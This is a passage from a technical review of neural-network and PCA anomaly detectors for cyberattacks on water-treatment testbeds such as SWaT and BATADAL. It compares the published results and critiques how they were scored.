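| Off | 695 mm | 3.00 | 1.61 | 4.61 |

The second record scores high because of the level and the third because of the pump, so continuous and on/off variables share one scale. If the network had predicted a larger standard deviation for the level, 6 mm, the second record would score only 3.26. The tolerance can therefore change with the state of the plant.

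### Results against a one-class SVM

Inoue and colleagues compared the network with a one-class SVM, which learned a boundary around four-record windows of normal data.

| | LSTM network | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.983 | 0.925 |
| Recall | 0.678 | 0.699 |
| F1 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Attacks with a recall of zero | 23 of 36 | 16 of 36 |
| Training time | About two weeks | 30 minutes |
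| Time to score the attack file | 8 hours | 10 minutes |

The two F1 scores are almost equal but not quite comparable, because the network's is computed over single records and the SVM's over windows of four records, where a window is abnormal if any of its records is. The SVM's score also depends on the rescaling of the attack file, which a live detector could not do. When the SVM used the scaling from the training file, as the network did, its F1 was only about 0.2 to 0.3, so the network did far better under conditions that a plant could reproduce.

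The network's weakness was that it missed 23 attacks completely. Its overall recall still reached 0.678, mainly because it caught one attack that lasted nearly ten hours. It was good at detecting when attackers had fixed a sensor at an abnormal value. When they set a flow meter in stage 4 to zero, for example, it flagged 98 per cent of the records in one attack and 93 per cent in another.

The network missed gradual changes. In attack 3, the attackers raised the LIT101 reading by 1 mm every second, and in attack 16 they lowered the stage 3 tank's reading at the same rate. A forecaster uses each false reading as an input for its next forecast, so its error may never exceed about a millimetre. The network also missed attacks that only operated an actuator, such as opening the inlet valve MV101 or switching on the backup pump P102. The SVM also scored zero on all of these attacks.

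More surprisingly, the network missed levels outside the allowed range. In attacks 7 and 32, the attackers pushed the level reading in stage 3 above its highest alarm limit. The SVM flagged about 90 per cent of each attack, while the network flagged none of either. A fixed limit on that sensor would have caught both, so a plant would benefit from keeping its ordinary alarms alongside such a network. However, the SVM missed similar attacks on two other tanks. It also missed attack 39, though the network flagged 94 per cent of it. The SVM raised false alarms on about 0.8 per cent of the normal windows. These seemed to come from abrupt but harmless changes, because a four-second window does not show longer trends.

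Ten of the 36 attacks involved a device in the first stage, and Inoue and colleagues' network scored zero on all ten. Goh and colleagues detected nine of what are probably the same ten attacks. Part of the gap arises because Goh and colleagues counted an attack as detected after a single alarm. Another likely cause is that Inoue and colleagues added up contributions from the whole plant and applied one threshold to the total, so ordinary variation in other stages could hide a small disturbance in one tank. Consistent with this, Kravchik and Shabtai's three-layer LSTM had an attack-level F1 of 0.78 when they trained it on the first stage alone and 0.63 when they trained it on all stages together.

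The network's memory may also have been too short. Inoue and colleagues truncated backpropagation every 100 seconds of data, so training could not directly teach the network to retain information for longer, although its hidden state could still do so. The tank in the earlier example, which gains 0.46 mm a second, takes almost 11 minutes to fill from 500 to 800 mm, much longer than the 100-second limit.

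### Better forecasts, but not better detection

Inoue and colleagues trained the network for 58 epochs, or passes through the normal data. The training error fell steadily, but the F1 on the attack data was almost at its best after the first epoch, at its worst between about 10 and 30 epochs, and high again at 58. For each version of the network, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the attack data, so a poor threshold cannot explain the dip.

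Developers usually set aside some normal data and stop training when the error on it begins to rise. Inoue and colleagues set aside the last day of the normal file, and the error began to rise after about 13 epochs. The network at that point was much worse at detecting attacks than the best versions. The researchers considered the normal file too short to spare enough data for a proper test, so the result may partly reflect an unusual day. But a plant without recorded attacks would have had only this method for choosing a version, and would have installed one of the worst versions.

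One possible explanation is that a plant changes little in a second, so a network can lower its error by relying more on the latest reading. Its forecasts then follow a false reading as closely as a true one. Kravchik and Shabtai also found that their LSTMs, despite having some of the lowest training errors, detected fewer attacks than convolutional networks that trained 15 to 40 times faster.

### Sequence-to-sequence networks

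Jonguk Kim, Jeong-Han Yun and Hyoung Chun Kim began with one network for the whole plant but found it inaccurate, as they report in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*. They then trained a separate network for each of the six stages, but did not use the stage 6 network for detection because the data has only two variables for that stage. Each network took about two hours to train. They trained each one twice from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lower training error, though the experience of Inoue and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that criterion.

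The sequence-to-sequence design comes from machine translation, where one LSTM reads a sentence and another writes its translation. Here the first LSTM, the encoder, reads 90 seconds of plant data. The second, the decoder, starts from the encoder's final state, receives the next nine seconds as a hint, and predicts the hundredth. A mechanism called attention also lets the decoder draw on the encoder's hidden states from any of the 90 seconds, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The last second of the hint is almost identical to the second the network must predict. Kim, Yun and Kim wanted this similarity because it brings the prediction error close to zero in normal operation, but it also makes it easy for the predictions to follow slowly falsified data.

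They combined the errors d₁ to dₙ of a stage's variables into one number:

D = (d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + … + dₙ⁴)^(1/4).

The fourth power gives large errors most of the weight. A single error of 3 gives D = 3, while nine errors of 1, which add up to 9, give D = 1.73.

The alarm depends on how fast D changes, not on its size. The method adds up D over a sliding window, leaving out the highest values because the network produces brief spikes even in normal operation. It then compares the totals of neighbouring windows:

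S = min(P₉₀ / (20 × P₂₀), 1).

P₉₀ and P₂₀ are the 90th and 20th percentiles of those totals. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds 0.3, which means P₉₀ is more than six times P₂₀. Kim, Yun and Kim chose this rule partly because the errors in stage 2 rose partway through the attack file and never came down, so a fixed threshold would have given a permanent alarm. Their settings are rules of thumb that depend on the dataset.

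Together, the five networks detected 29 of the 36 attacks, including attack 30 and all the others on the first stage. This is a lenient count because it includes alarms up to 15 minutes after an attack, which Kim, Yun and Kim allowed because the plant remains disturbed for some time. In attack 41, the attackers lowered a level reading by 0.5 mm a second. The error grew slowly and then dropped sharply when the true reading returned, so the score was low at the start of the attack and high at its end, and an operator would have learned of the attack only when it was over.

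Five of the seven misses are excusable. Attack 4 opened a valve that the historian does not record. Attack 14 failed because the tank was already full, and in attack 29 a mechanical interlock stopped the pumps from starting. Attacks 13 and 24 had little effect. Attacks 19 and 25 were real misses. Attack 19 set a conductivity reading to 16 microsiemens per centimetre, just above its normal range of less than 15. Attack 25 set the level in stage 4 to 1,000 mm, which produced a noticeable error, but S reached only about 0.2.

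In attack 35, the attackers switched off pump P101 and kept its backup, P102, from starting. P102 had been off throughout the week of training data, so the first-stage network could not learn when it should start and always predicted that it would be off. Its failure to start matched the prediction, and S stayed at 0.2 in that stage. The attack counts as found only because the disturbance reached stage 3, where S rose to 0.45.

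The networks also raised 67 false alarms, many of them at the same time. Merging duplicates left 13. Six were reactions to an attack on a different stage, and two came more than 15 minutes after an attack while the plant was still recovering, so an operator would hardly call those eight false. The other five (six in one of the paper's tables) had no connection to an attack, and all but one came from stage 2. A salt-dosing pump there had never changed state in the training data, so the network probably treated any change as an attack. The method is also meant to locate the attacked devices, and it correctly identified 25 of 53 attacked points.

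### MAD-GAN

*MAD-GAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trains two LSTMs against each other. The generator turns random numbers into imitation plant data, and the discriminator learns to tell the imitations from real normal data. To judge a new stretch of data, the method searches for the random input that makes the generator's output most similar to it, so it reconstructs the data instead of forecasting it. The score is a weighted sum of the remaining difference and the discriminator's output. The best F1 on SWaT was 0.77, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.64, slightly below the result of Inoue and colleagues. Li and colleagues claim nearly 100 per cent for both precision and recall, but none of the versions in their results achieves both. The version with almost perfect recall had a precision of 0.12, no better than raising an alarm on every record. Recall also varied widely from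 one training epoch to the next, and Li and colleagues selected the version with the F1 of 0.77 by its score on the attack data.

### An LSTM on a small industrial controller

Joshi and colleagues wanted a network small enough to run on a PLC, whereas Inoue and colleagues had needed a cluster machine to run theirs. Joshi and colleagues' Ti-iLSTM reads only ten of SWaT's 51 variables. To choose them, they removed variables that largely duplicated others, then ranked the rest with a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees. The LSTM has 16 units and reads five records at a time. It trains on 1,000 records, discards them and moves on to the next 1,000, so the full dataset never has to fit in memory.

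Ti-iLSTM is a classifier, so it needs examples of anomalies. Joshi and colleagues did not use SWaT's attack labels. They wrote three rules and labelled a record as anomalous if it broke any of them:

1. When pump P101 is on, the level LIT101 should change.
2. When valve MV101 is open, the flow meter FIT101 should not read zero.
3. When an actuator such as P101 switches on or off, the related sensor should respond.

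On a July 2019 release of SWaT data, the network reached an F1 of 0.981. Without retraining, it reached 0.957 on WADI, the water distribution testbed. Joshi and colleagues compare the SWaT result with F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 for larger detectors, but their network's score measures how well it reproduces the three rules, which is a different task. A short program that applied the rules directly would score 1. The first rule would catch a frozen level like the one in attack 30, but it would also flag normal operation whenever the inflow balances the pump.

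On WADI, the rules seem to flag a great deal of normal operation. They label 60 per cent of the test records as anomalous, but by Li and colleagues' count, attacks take up only about 6 per cent of WADI's attack file. Against these labels, a detector that flagged every record would have an F1 of 0.75. Joshi and colleagues also describe shuffling the training records before cutting them into windows. If they did, the five records in a window were not consecutive, and the LSTM had no real sequence to learn from.

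The hardware test is more informative. The detector used 709 MB of memory on a commercial Raspberry Pi-based PLC with 4 GB. An LSTM of this size has fewer than 2,000 weights, which take up about 7 KB, so nearly all of the memory must have gone to the surrounding software and data. A leaner program could probably run on a much smaller controller. Joshi and colleagues tested the detector on logged data, not a live plant, and did not measure whether it can keep up with the PLC's control cycle.

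## One-dimensional convolutional networks

An LSTM processes its records one second at a time, which makes training slow. In 2018 Kravchik and Shabtai tried a simpler network that processes a fixed stretch of recent data at once. They borrowed it from image recognition, where a convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across a picture to pick out features such as edges. A one-dimensional CNN slides its filters along time instead. Engineers had already used such networks to find faulty motor bearings from the current a motor draws, but as far as Kravchik and Shabtai knew, nobody had used one to detect cyberattacks on an industrial plant.

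### A convolution along time

A filter, or kernel, is a short list of weights. A kernel of two multiplies two neighbouring readings by one weight each, adds the results and moves on by one second:

h(t) = w₁ x(t−1) + w₂ x(t) + b.

Suppose a level sensor records 500, 500, 503, 506 and 506 mm, the weights are −1 and 1, and the constant b is zero. The output is 0, 3, 3, 0, so this filter measures how fast the level rises. With weights of ½ and ½, the output would be 500, 501.5, 504.5, 506, a smoothed copy of the signal. Training sets the weights. A layer has many filters; the networks in Kravchik and Shabtai's comparison had 32.

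Because the same two weights apply at every position, the filter responds to a rise whenever it happens. It also has far fewer weights than a fully connected layer, in which each unit has a separate weight for every reading, or 200 weights for 200 seconds of a single variable.

After each convolution, the network replaces negative values with zero and then applies max-pooling, which typically keeps the larger of each pair of neighbouring outputs. In the example, 0, 3, 3, 0 becomes 3, 3. This halves the length of the series, so a filter in the next layer covers a longer period. With a kernel of two and pooling in pairs, an output of the first layer depends on three seconds of data, and an output of the fourth layer depends on 31. A final fully connected layer combines the outputs from the whole window into a forecast. Kravchik and Shabtai at first had their networks forecast as many seconds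 as the input contained, but got better results by forecasting only the next second.

The network receives no information from before the window. The window is still long enough to show whether a tank is filling or draining, because a tank that gains 0.46 mm a second rises by more than 90 mm in 200 seconds. But when a pump runs throughout the window, the network cannot distinguish whether it has been on for five minutes or five hours.

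### Relating the variables to one another

Many one-dimensional convolutional layers combine all their input series at every step, but Kravchik and Shabtai ran the filters over each variable separately. Only the final fully connected layer of such a network can relate the tank level to the pump, and that relation is the main clue in attack 30.

They made two additions to help with this. One was a fully connected layer at the input, which turns each second's readings into a larger set of values, each a weighted combination of all the variables. One of these values could represent inflow minus outflow, for example, and the filters could then follow it over time.

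The other was to give the network the difference between each variable and its earlier value, x(t) − x(t−lag), alongside the variable itself. With a lag of 60 seconds, the difference would be about 28 mm for the filling tank and zero for a frozen reading. Adding the differences improved the results slightly, but adding differences of differences did not improve them further.

Kravchik and Shabtai scaled every variable, including the on/off ones, to the range from 0 to 1. The network can therefore forecast that a pump is partly on, and the alarm rule has to account for the resulting errors.

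### The alarm rule at work

The alarm rule judges each error against the usual errors of the same variable. Suppose the error on a level sensor is 0.08, which would be 24 mm on a sensor with a range of 300 mm. If the sensor's errors have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the normalised error is

z = |0.08 − 0.01| / 0.02 = 3.5,

which is above a threshold T of 2.5. On a less predictable sensor, with a mean error of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the same error would give a z of only 1.

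The alarm goes off only if the largest z stays above T for W consecutive seconds. The largest z can come from different variables during that time, so a disturbance that spreads from a valve to a flow meter and then to a tank can still trigger the alarm.

The drawback is a delay of at least W. SWaT's shortest attack lasted 100 seconds, so with the longest setting, 300 seconds, the detector could catch it only if the plant stayed disturbed for several minutes.

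Kravchik and Shabtai chose the T and W that gave the best F1 on the attacks, separately for each network and each stage, which inflates the scores. The normalisation has a similar problem. They reported in 2019 that the rule worked better on SWaT with error statistics from the test data than with statistics from the training data. A live detector could update its statistics as readings arrive, but it could not have statistics for the whole test period in advance.

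The 2019 paper also describes a way to choose T and W without attack data. The engineer sets an acceptable number of false alarms on held-back data, then picks the most sensitive combination of threshold and duration that stays within that limit. This version divides each error by that variable's largest error in training, instead of using the mean and standard deviation.

### Why they counted attacks

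Kravchik and Shabtai tuned and compared their networks mainly by attack-level scores, and explained this choice with the slow recovery after attack 30. An alarm during the recovery is correct, because the plant is still disturbed, but record-level scoring counts every second of it as false. They therefore extended each attack by a fixed time and counted it as detected if an alarm overlapped the extended period.

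Their other reason was that attack records are a small minority in SWaT's attack file and would be even rarer in a real plant. They thought this imbalance made record-level precision and recall less accurate.

They are right about the labels, but the extension also gives full credit for an alarm that starts only after the attack ends, when the false reading jumps back to the true one. The four-layer CNN detected attack 30 in every run, but the results do not show whether the alarms came during the attack or in the recovery period.

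### Speed, size and detection

With only 36 attacks, missing one more attack changes the score noticeably, and the results varied from run to run. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore trained each configuration several times, usually five to ten, and averaged the scores. The attack-level F1 scores below come from the preprint of their 2018 paper.

| Network | Training time per epoch | Model size | F1, stage 3 only | F1, whole plant |
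|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional layers | 51 s | 275 KB | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 4 convolutional layers | 64 s | 517 KB | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 8 convolutional layers | 88 s | 65,842 KB | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 4 convolutional and 3 LSTM layers | 214 s | 23,498 KB | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 3 LSTM layers | 2,350 s | 15,895 KB | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The four-layer CNN took 64 seconds for a pass through the training data, and the LSTM took 2,350. The CNN trains faster because a filter can process all positions in the window at the same time, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order. The CNN was also about a thirtieth of the LSTM's size, and it scored higher on the whole plant and on each of the first five stages.

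Convolutional networks can be large, however. The eight-layer CNN was four times as large as the LSTM because Kravchik and Shabtai typically doubled the number of filters with each layer. At that rate, a network with 32 filters in its first layer would have 4,096 in its eighth.

The difference in speed matters more for development than for operation. The LSTM processed the test data in less than ten minutes, so it would easily keep up with a plant that logs one record a second. But training for the maximum of 100 epochs would take about 65 hours for the LSTM and under two hours for the four-layer CNN. With two workstations, the researchers could try many more CNNs than LSTMs. They reported the best configuration of each type, so the CNNs' lead may be partly due to the larger number of configurations tried.

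Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that convolutional networks outperform recurrent ones. Their results support this for recurrent networks made only of LSTM layers. But their hybrid, which feeds the output of four convolutional layers to three LSTM layers, had the highest average score on each of stages 2 to 5, though its lead was less than 0.01 on stages 4 and 5. Convolution shortens the series before it reaches the LSTM layers, which may make their memory easier to train. On the whole plant, the hybrid did worse than the four-layer CNN.

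In 2019 they also tested an eight-layer CNN on BATADAL, the simulated town water network with hourly records. Each forecast used the previous 18 hours of data. The CNN detected all seven attacks, with one false alarm and a record-level F1 of 0.833, but their autoencoder did better on the same data.

*Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches* (Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek, 2026) also reports its best BATADAL result for a plain one-dimensional CNN, out of five designs that included hybrids with LSTM and graph layers. The CNN's F1 was only 0.620, and none of the five exceeded an F1 of 0.51 on SWaT. The paper wrongly describes SWaT as having 51 sensors and 26 actuators, when it has 51 variables in total, so these low scores are weak evidence against the networks.

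### One network for each stage

Kravchik and Shabtai got the best result in their 2018 preprint by training a separate four-layer CNN for each stage of the plant and combining the detections. This ensemble reached an attack-level F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for a single four-layer network trained on the whole plant and 0.78 for one with eight layers.

This result casts doubt on the claim that neural networks learn how all the variables in a plant depend on one another. Each network in the ensemble receives data from only one stage, so none can learn that pump P101 in stage 1 supplies the tank in stage 3. In attack 26, the attackers kept P101 running and set the level reading of the stage 3 tank to 801 mm. The ensemble detected this attack in every run, although none of its networks could compare the pump's state with the tank's level reading. Most of SWaT's attacks seem to leave a trace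 within a single stage, so a high score on this dataset is little evidence that a detector has learned plant-wide dependencies.

Kravchik and Shabtai suspected that their whole-plant networks were too small to capture the dependencies between stages, including the delays, and that their hardware ruled out larger ones. The scores fit this explanation, rising from 0.63 with two layers to 0.69 with four and 0.78 with eight. The thresholds may have contributed too, as they probably did for Inoue and colleagues. Each stage had its own T and W, while the whole-plant network had a single pair.

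Dividing the plant further did not help. In 2019 Kravchik and Shabtai compared networks for single variables with networks for all the variables of one PLC or several related PLCs. A single-variable network tended to base its forecast on the variable's last few values, so it detected little except abrupt changes. Making it forecast further ahead detected more attacks but also raised more false alarms. The networks for whole PLCs learned how the variables depend on one another and detected attacks more completely.

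Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, found the opposite with reconstruction detectors. They scored each detector by the harmonic mean of record-level precision and attack-level recall. A set of small autoencoders, one for each variable, scored 0.571 on the SWaT dataset. An LSTM autoencoder that combined the variables scored 0.516, and a convolutional one scored 0.473.

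Garg and colleagues give two possible reasons. In most of these attacks, a variable departs from its own past behaviour, which can be detected without data from other variables. A network that receives all the variables may also learn accidental correlations. On WADI, the convolutional and single-variable autoencoders scored almost the same, at 0.513 and 0.511, and across all seven datasets the differences between the three designs were not statistically significant. The comparison suggests that combining variables has little benefit on SWaT, but it does not prove that doing so is harmful.

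### How many attacks did the network find?

In the preprint, Kravchik and Shabtai report that the ensemble found 32 of the 36 attacks with no false alarms (a precision of 1). The abstract of the published version gives 31 attacks and three false alarms, and their 2019 paper also gives 31. The published numbers imply a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.89, slightly below the preprint's 0.92.

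The preprint's stated recall of 0.853 is also inconsistent with its count of 32 attacks found out of 36, which would give a recall of 0.889. The reason may be that the count includes every attack the method found in at least one run, and it found three of them (numbers 25, 31 and 35) in only a fifth of the runs. Adding up the detection rates for individual attacks gives an average of 29.5 attacks per run. A plant would install one trained version, so its operators should expect it to find 29 or 30. Attacks 25 and 35 were also hard for the sequence-to-sequence networks to detect.

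The method never found attacks 4, 13, 14 and 29, which failed or had little effect on the plant.

The preprint gives conflicting record-level scores for the whole-plant network. Its text reports an F1 of 0.817 with four layers and 0.861 with eight, but one of its tables lists 0.861 as the attack-level score and 0.766 as the record-level score. Inoue and colleagues' LSTM had scored 0.803, so the whole-plant CNN outperformed it according to the text but not according to the table. The preprint reports the ensemble's record-level F1 only once, as 0.860, which is higher than the LSTM's. In 2019 Kravchik and Shabtai gave the CNN's score as 0.871, without specifying whether this was the ensemble.

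### A search over architectures

Kravchik and Shabtai designed their networks by hand and then tuned the settings. Shalyga, Filonov and Lavrentyev, of the security company Kaspersky, automated more of the design in *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018). They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate networks, combines the better ones and makes random changes. They ran it on convolutional, recurrent and dense networks. A dense network has only fully connected layers, without filters or memory.

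The population held ten networks, and each new one had three parents. For a choice such as the type of layer, the algorithm took the option most common among the parents. For a number such as the size of a layer, it wrote the parents' values in binary and took a majority vote on each digit, so parents with 12, 5 and 15 units (1100, 0101 and 1111) produced a layer of 13 (1101). Finding the best design took 33 hours of computing.

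| Type of network | Record-level F1 | NAB score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.812 | 69.6 |
| Convolutional | 0.808 | 34.2 |
| Recurrent | 0.796 | 36.9 |

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB) score is higher when attacks are detected early, and it gives short and long attacks equal weight. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. The three network types had almost equal F1 scores, but the dense network's NAB score was about twice as high as the others'.

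The best dense network had just four layers. It read 200 seconds of data, skipped the next 50 and forecast the four seconds after that. Shalyga and colleagues left the gap to discourage the network from copying the last values it received. They raised each forecast error to the sixth power, instead of the fourth as in the sequence-to-sequence method. They then averaged the errors, giving more weight to the more predictable variables. Smoothing the result over time removed many false alarms.

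The detector's threshold was the 99th percentile of the error on the training data, so a plant with no recorded attacks could set it the same way. The detector found 25 of the 34 attacks counted and raised seven false alarms. This gives an attack-level F1 of 0.76, close to the 0.78 of Kravchik and Shabtai's eight-layer CNN for the whole plant, even though that network's threshold was tuned on the attacks.

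This is evidence that convolution is not essential for good results on SWaT, but the ranking of the three types is uncertain because a different selection criterion might have favoured another type. The genetic algorithm selected networks by their forecasting error on the training data, but Inoue et al. and Kravchik and Shabtai had both found that a lower training error does not reliably mean better detection.

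The benefit of the gap is also unclear. A second network described by Shalyga and colleagues, with the same 200-second input, 50-second gap and four-second forecast, found only 18 attacks, with an F1 of 0.746. Their table of individual attacks is unreliable. It lists a recall of 0.998 and a delay of 67 seconds for the network on an attack that lasted minutes, and a recall of 0.03 on the attack that lasted almost ten hours. The first two figures fit only the ten-hour attack, so some rows are probably misaligned.

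## Autoencoders and the linear method that matched them

In Kaspersky's automated search, a plain dense network detected attacks on SWaT about as well as networks with filters or memory. An autoencoder can be just as plain, but it reconstructs its input instead of forecasting. In a 2019 study, published in a journal in 2022, Kravchik and Shabtai compared autoencoders with their own convolutional networks and with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method. A version of PCA scored highest on SWaT.

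### Encoder, code and decoder

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the readings into a list of numbers called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into a full set of readings. In the simplest case,

c = φ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂c + b₂.

Here x is the record, c is the code, x̂ is the restored record and φ is a nonlinear function such as max(0, s). Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimize the average squared difference between x and x̂ on normal records. The autoencoder is "undercomplete" if the code has fewer numbers than the record.

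Suppose a pipe has two flow meters and no branch between them, so in normal operation both always show the same flow. A code of one number is enough for this pair, because the encoder can average the two readings and the decoder can output that average twice. If both meters read 2.5 cubic metres an hour, the network reproduces them exactly. If an attacker sets the second reading to zero, the average falls to 1.25, so the network outputs 1.25 for both meters and each has an error of 1.25.

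The code has to be short for this to work. With a code of two numbers, the network could copy both readings and restore the false record as accurately as a true one.

### Taormina and Galelli's detector

Riccardo Taormina and Stefano Galelli, of the university that built SWaT, proposed autoencoders for water networks in *Real-Time Detection of Cyber-Physical Attacks on Water Distribution Systems Using Deep Learning* (2017). They developed the idea in *Deep-Learning Approach to the Detection and Localization of Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2018), using the BATADAL data. They trained the autoencoder only on normal records, and it found every attack in the data. Kravchik and Shabtai report its record-level F1 as 0.886.

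BATADAL is a good test of this approach because the attackers hid some of their actions. According to the organisers' report, *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018), the attackers replaced some readings with those from the same hour one or two days earlier. An autoencoder can detect such a replay if the old values do not fit the true readings from the rest of the network. Taormina and Galelli's published code, *AutoEncoders for Event Detection (AEED)*, comes with a similar explanation, that the method finds inconsistencies in the physical relationships between readings.

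A flaw in the simulation may have made one attack easier to detect. In attack 12, the attackers reported a false low level for a tank, so the PLC kept the inlet valve open and the tank overflowed. The organisers say the attackers also replayed the valve's status, but Kravchik and Shabtai found its true status in the data. They also noticed that the tank returned to its usual cycle immediately after the attack, although a real tank would need time to get rid of the extra water.

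### Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder

Kravchik and Shabtai tried several kinds of autoencoder, including ones built from LSTM layers and denoising ones, which learn to restore a clean record from a copy with random noise added. The simplest undercomplete design detected attacks best. It has up to four layers:

1. An optional layer adds random noise to the input.
2. A fully connected layer widens the input, to three times its size in the BATADAL tests.
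3. An encoding layer compresses the result to half as many numbers as the original input.
4. A decoding layer restores the input.

The network widens the input before compressing it so that it can represent a larger range of functions. Each extra value is a nonlinear combination of the readings, so the encoder can form the code from many such combinations.

The input can be a sequence of records instead of a single one. For example, five records of 42 variables contain 210 numbers, which the network compresses to 105. Detection was much better when Kravchik and Shabtai measured the error over the whole sequence, not just over the points to be predicted.

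Long sequences make the model large because the encoder has a separate weight for every reading at every position. On BATADAL, the model took up 67 KB with single records and 20,957 KB with sequences of 18, so its size grew roughly with the square of the length. A four-layer CNN took up 697 KB with sequences of the same length.

When Kravchik and Shabtai set the alarm without attack data, several combinations of threshold T and duration W may stay within the allowed number of false alarms. To choose one, they list the candidate values of each parameter in increasing order and give each value a weight equal to its position divided by the length of its list. Durations of 5, 10, 15 and 20 records, for instance, have weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They pick the combination with the smallest product of the two weights.

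Choosing the smallest product tends to favour lopsided combinations. Suppose there are also four candidate thresholds, and only two combinations are worth considering. The second threshold with the third duration has a product of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The lowest threshold with the longest duration has a smaller product, 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so the method chooses that combination. The resulting detector would react to small disturbances but miss any that ended within 20 records, however large they were.

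### Why variational autoencoders did worse

A variational autoencoder does not compute a fixed code. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Training minimises the restoration error plus a penalty for codes that stray from a standard normal distribution:

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

The penalty is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. It keeps the codes in a known region, so a user can draw a random code from that region and have the decoder produce a realistic new example. This makes the design popular for generating images.

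A detector has no need to generate new examples, and the random draw makes the restoration less precise. If the usual error on a tank level rises from 1 mm to 4 mm, the threshold has to rise too, and the detector misses smaller deviations. Kravchik and Shabtai blame the design's generative nature for its less precise predictions and lower recall. They found a consistent gap in the average F1 on BATADAL:

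| Records in the sequence | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.773 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.879 | 0.864 | 0.889 | 0.869 |

The best variational autoencoder scored 0.783 with three false alarms, while the best plain one scored 0.919 with none. One of the seven contest entries combined a variational autoencoder with a set of physical rules. It found all seven attacks but flagged 541 of the 1,682 normal hours, according to Taormina and colleagues. The rules may have caused some of those false alarms.

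### Detection by frequency

Many signals in a plant repeat. The Fourier transform measures how strongly a signal contains a wave of each frequency. For a window of N readings f(0) to f(N−1), the strength of the wave that completes k cycles in the window is the size of

F(k) = Σ f(n) e^(−2πikn/N),

where the sum runs over all the readings and i is the square root of −1. The energy at that frequency is |F(k)|².

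Kravchik and Shabtai used this to prepare the input for an autoencoder:

1. Find the frequency with the most energy in each variable. On BATADAL, the corresponding period is 24 hours.
2. Cut the signal into overlapping windows of one to two periods.
3. Transform each window and add up the energy in each of ten frequency bands.
4. Keep the two or three bands with the most energy and give their values to the autoencoder.

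An attack that makes a pump start and stop rapidly shifts the signal's energy to higher frequencies, even if each reading is normal on its own. Kravchik and Shabtai also expected slow attacks to stand out in the frequency domain, because a slow change is spread thinly over time but concentrated in a few frequencies. These include attacks that a detector working on the raw readings usually misses.

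For a brief attack, the reverse is true. In a window of 36 hourly readings, a wave with an amplitude of 1 metre that completes a whole number of cycles (fewer than 18) has |F| = 18 at its own frequency, so its energy there is 324. A 1-metre spike that lasts one hour has |F| = 1 at every frequency, so its energy at each frequency is 1.

On BATADAL, the frequency version reached an F1 of 0.937, higher than the plain autoencoder's 0.919. The data suit the method well because even the shortest attack in the test file lasts 30 hours, longer than the daily cycle. The window still cannot be too long. In one set of tests, F1 fell from 0.897 with a 36-hour window to 0.631 with a 128-hour one, though some other settings changed too.

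SWaT is less suitable because it has many short attacks close together. When two fall in the same window, the detector usually reports one long attack, and the normal records between them count as false alarms. Even so, the frequency version scored 0.873, compared with 0.844 for the plain autoencoder.

Kravchik and Shabtai could not use the method on WADI. Only 44 of WADI's variables had a clear main frequency, with a period of 24 hours. The attacks last about ten minutes, or 0.7 per cent of a window that long. The testbed's operators explained that consumer demand drives the plant and that the pattern of demand changed every hour.

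### PCA reconstruction

PCA can do the same job as an autoencoder without any nonlinear functions. The steps are as follows:

1. Compute the mean m of the normal records and subtract it from each one.
2. Find the direction in which the records vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on.
3. Keep the first few directions as the columns of a matrix V. Kravchik and Shabtai kept half as many directions as there were variables.
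4. Compress a new record x by measuring how far it lies along each direction: y = (x − m)V.
5. Restore it from those distances, x̂ = m + yVᵀ, and take the difference between x and x̂ as the residual.

For the two flow meters, all normal records lie on the line where the readings are equal, so the first direction is (0.707, 0.707). Suppose the mean is (2, 2) and an attacker changes the record to (2.5, 0). Subtracting the mean gives (0.5, −2), whose component along the first direction is −1.06. The restored record is therefore (1.25, 1.25), the same as the autoencoder's.

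In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) recount an older proof that a fully trained autoencoder without nonlinear functions keeps the same directions as PCA. Comparing PCA with an ordinary autoencoder is therefore a fairly direct test of whether the nonlinear functions help.

PCA also needs no iterative training, because a standard matrix calculation finds the best directions in one step. With single BATADAL records as input, the calculation took 0.06 seconds, while the autoencoder took 0.27 seconds for each of its many passes through the data.

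Contestants in BATADAL had already used PCA. One team, Abokifa and colleagues, looked for anomalies in the compressed values y, which mix many readings and have no direct physical meaning. Kravchik and Shabtai instead reconstructed the original variables, so they could apply the same alarm rules to PCA as to the neural networks.

They also joined several consecutive records into one longer record before applying PCA, and later learned that chemical engineers had described this idea in 1995 as dynamic PCA. Joining records matters for a water tank because the water balance is a linear relation between successive levels and the flows. A single record contains only the current level, so PCA on single records cannot capture how the change in level relates to the flow.

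### The scores on three datasets

The SWaT results below are record-level scores.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on windows of seven records | 0.920 | 0.841 | 0.879 |
| Autoencoder on frequencies | 0.924 | 0.827 | 0.873 |
| 1D CNN | 0.968 | 0.791 | 0.871 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.844 |
| PCA on single records | 0.885 | 0.759 | 0.817 |

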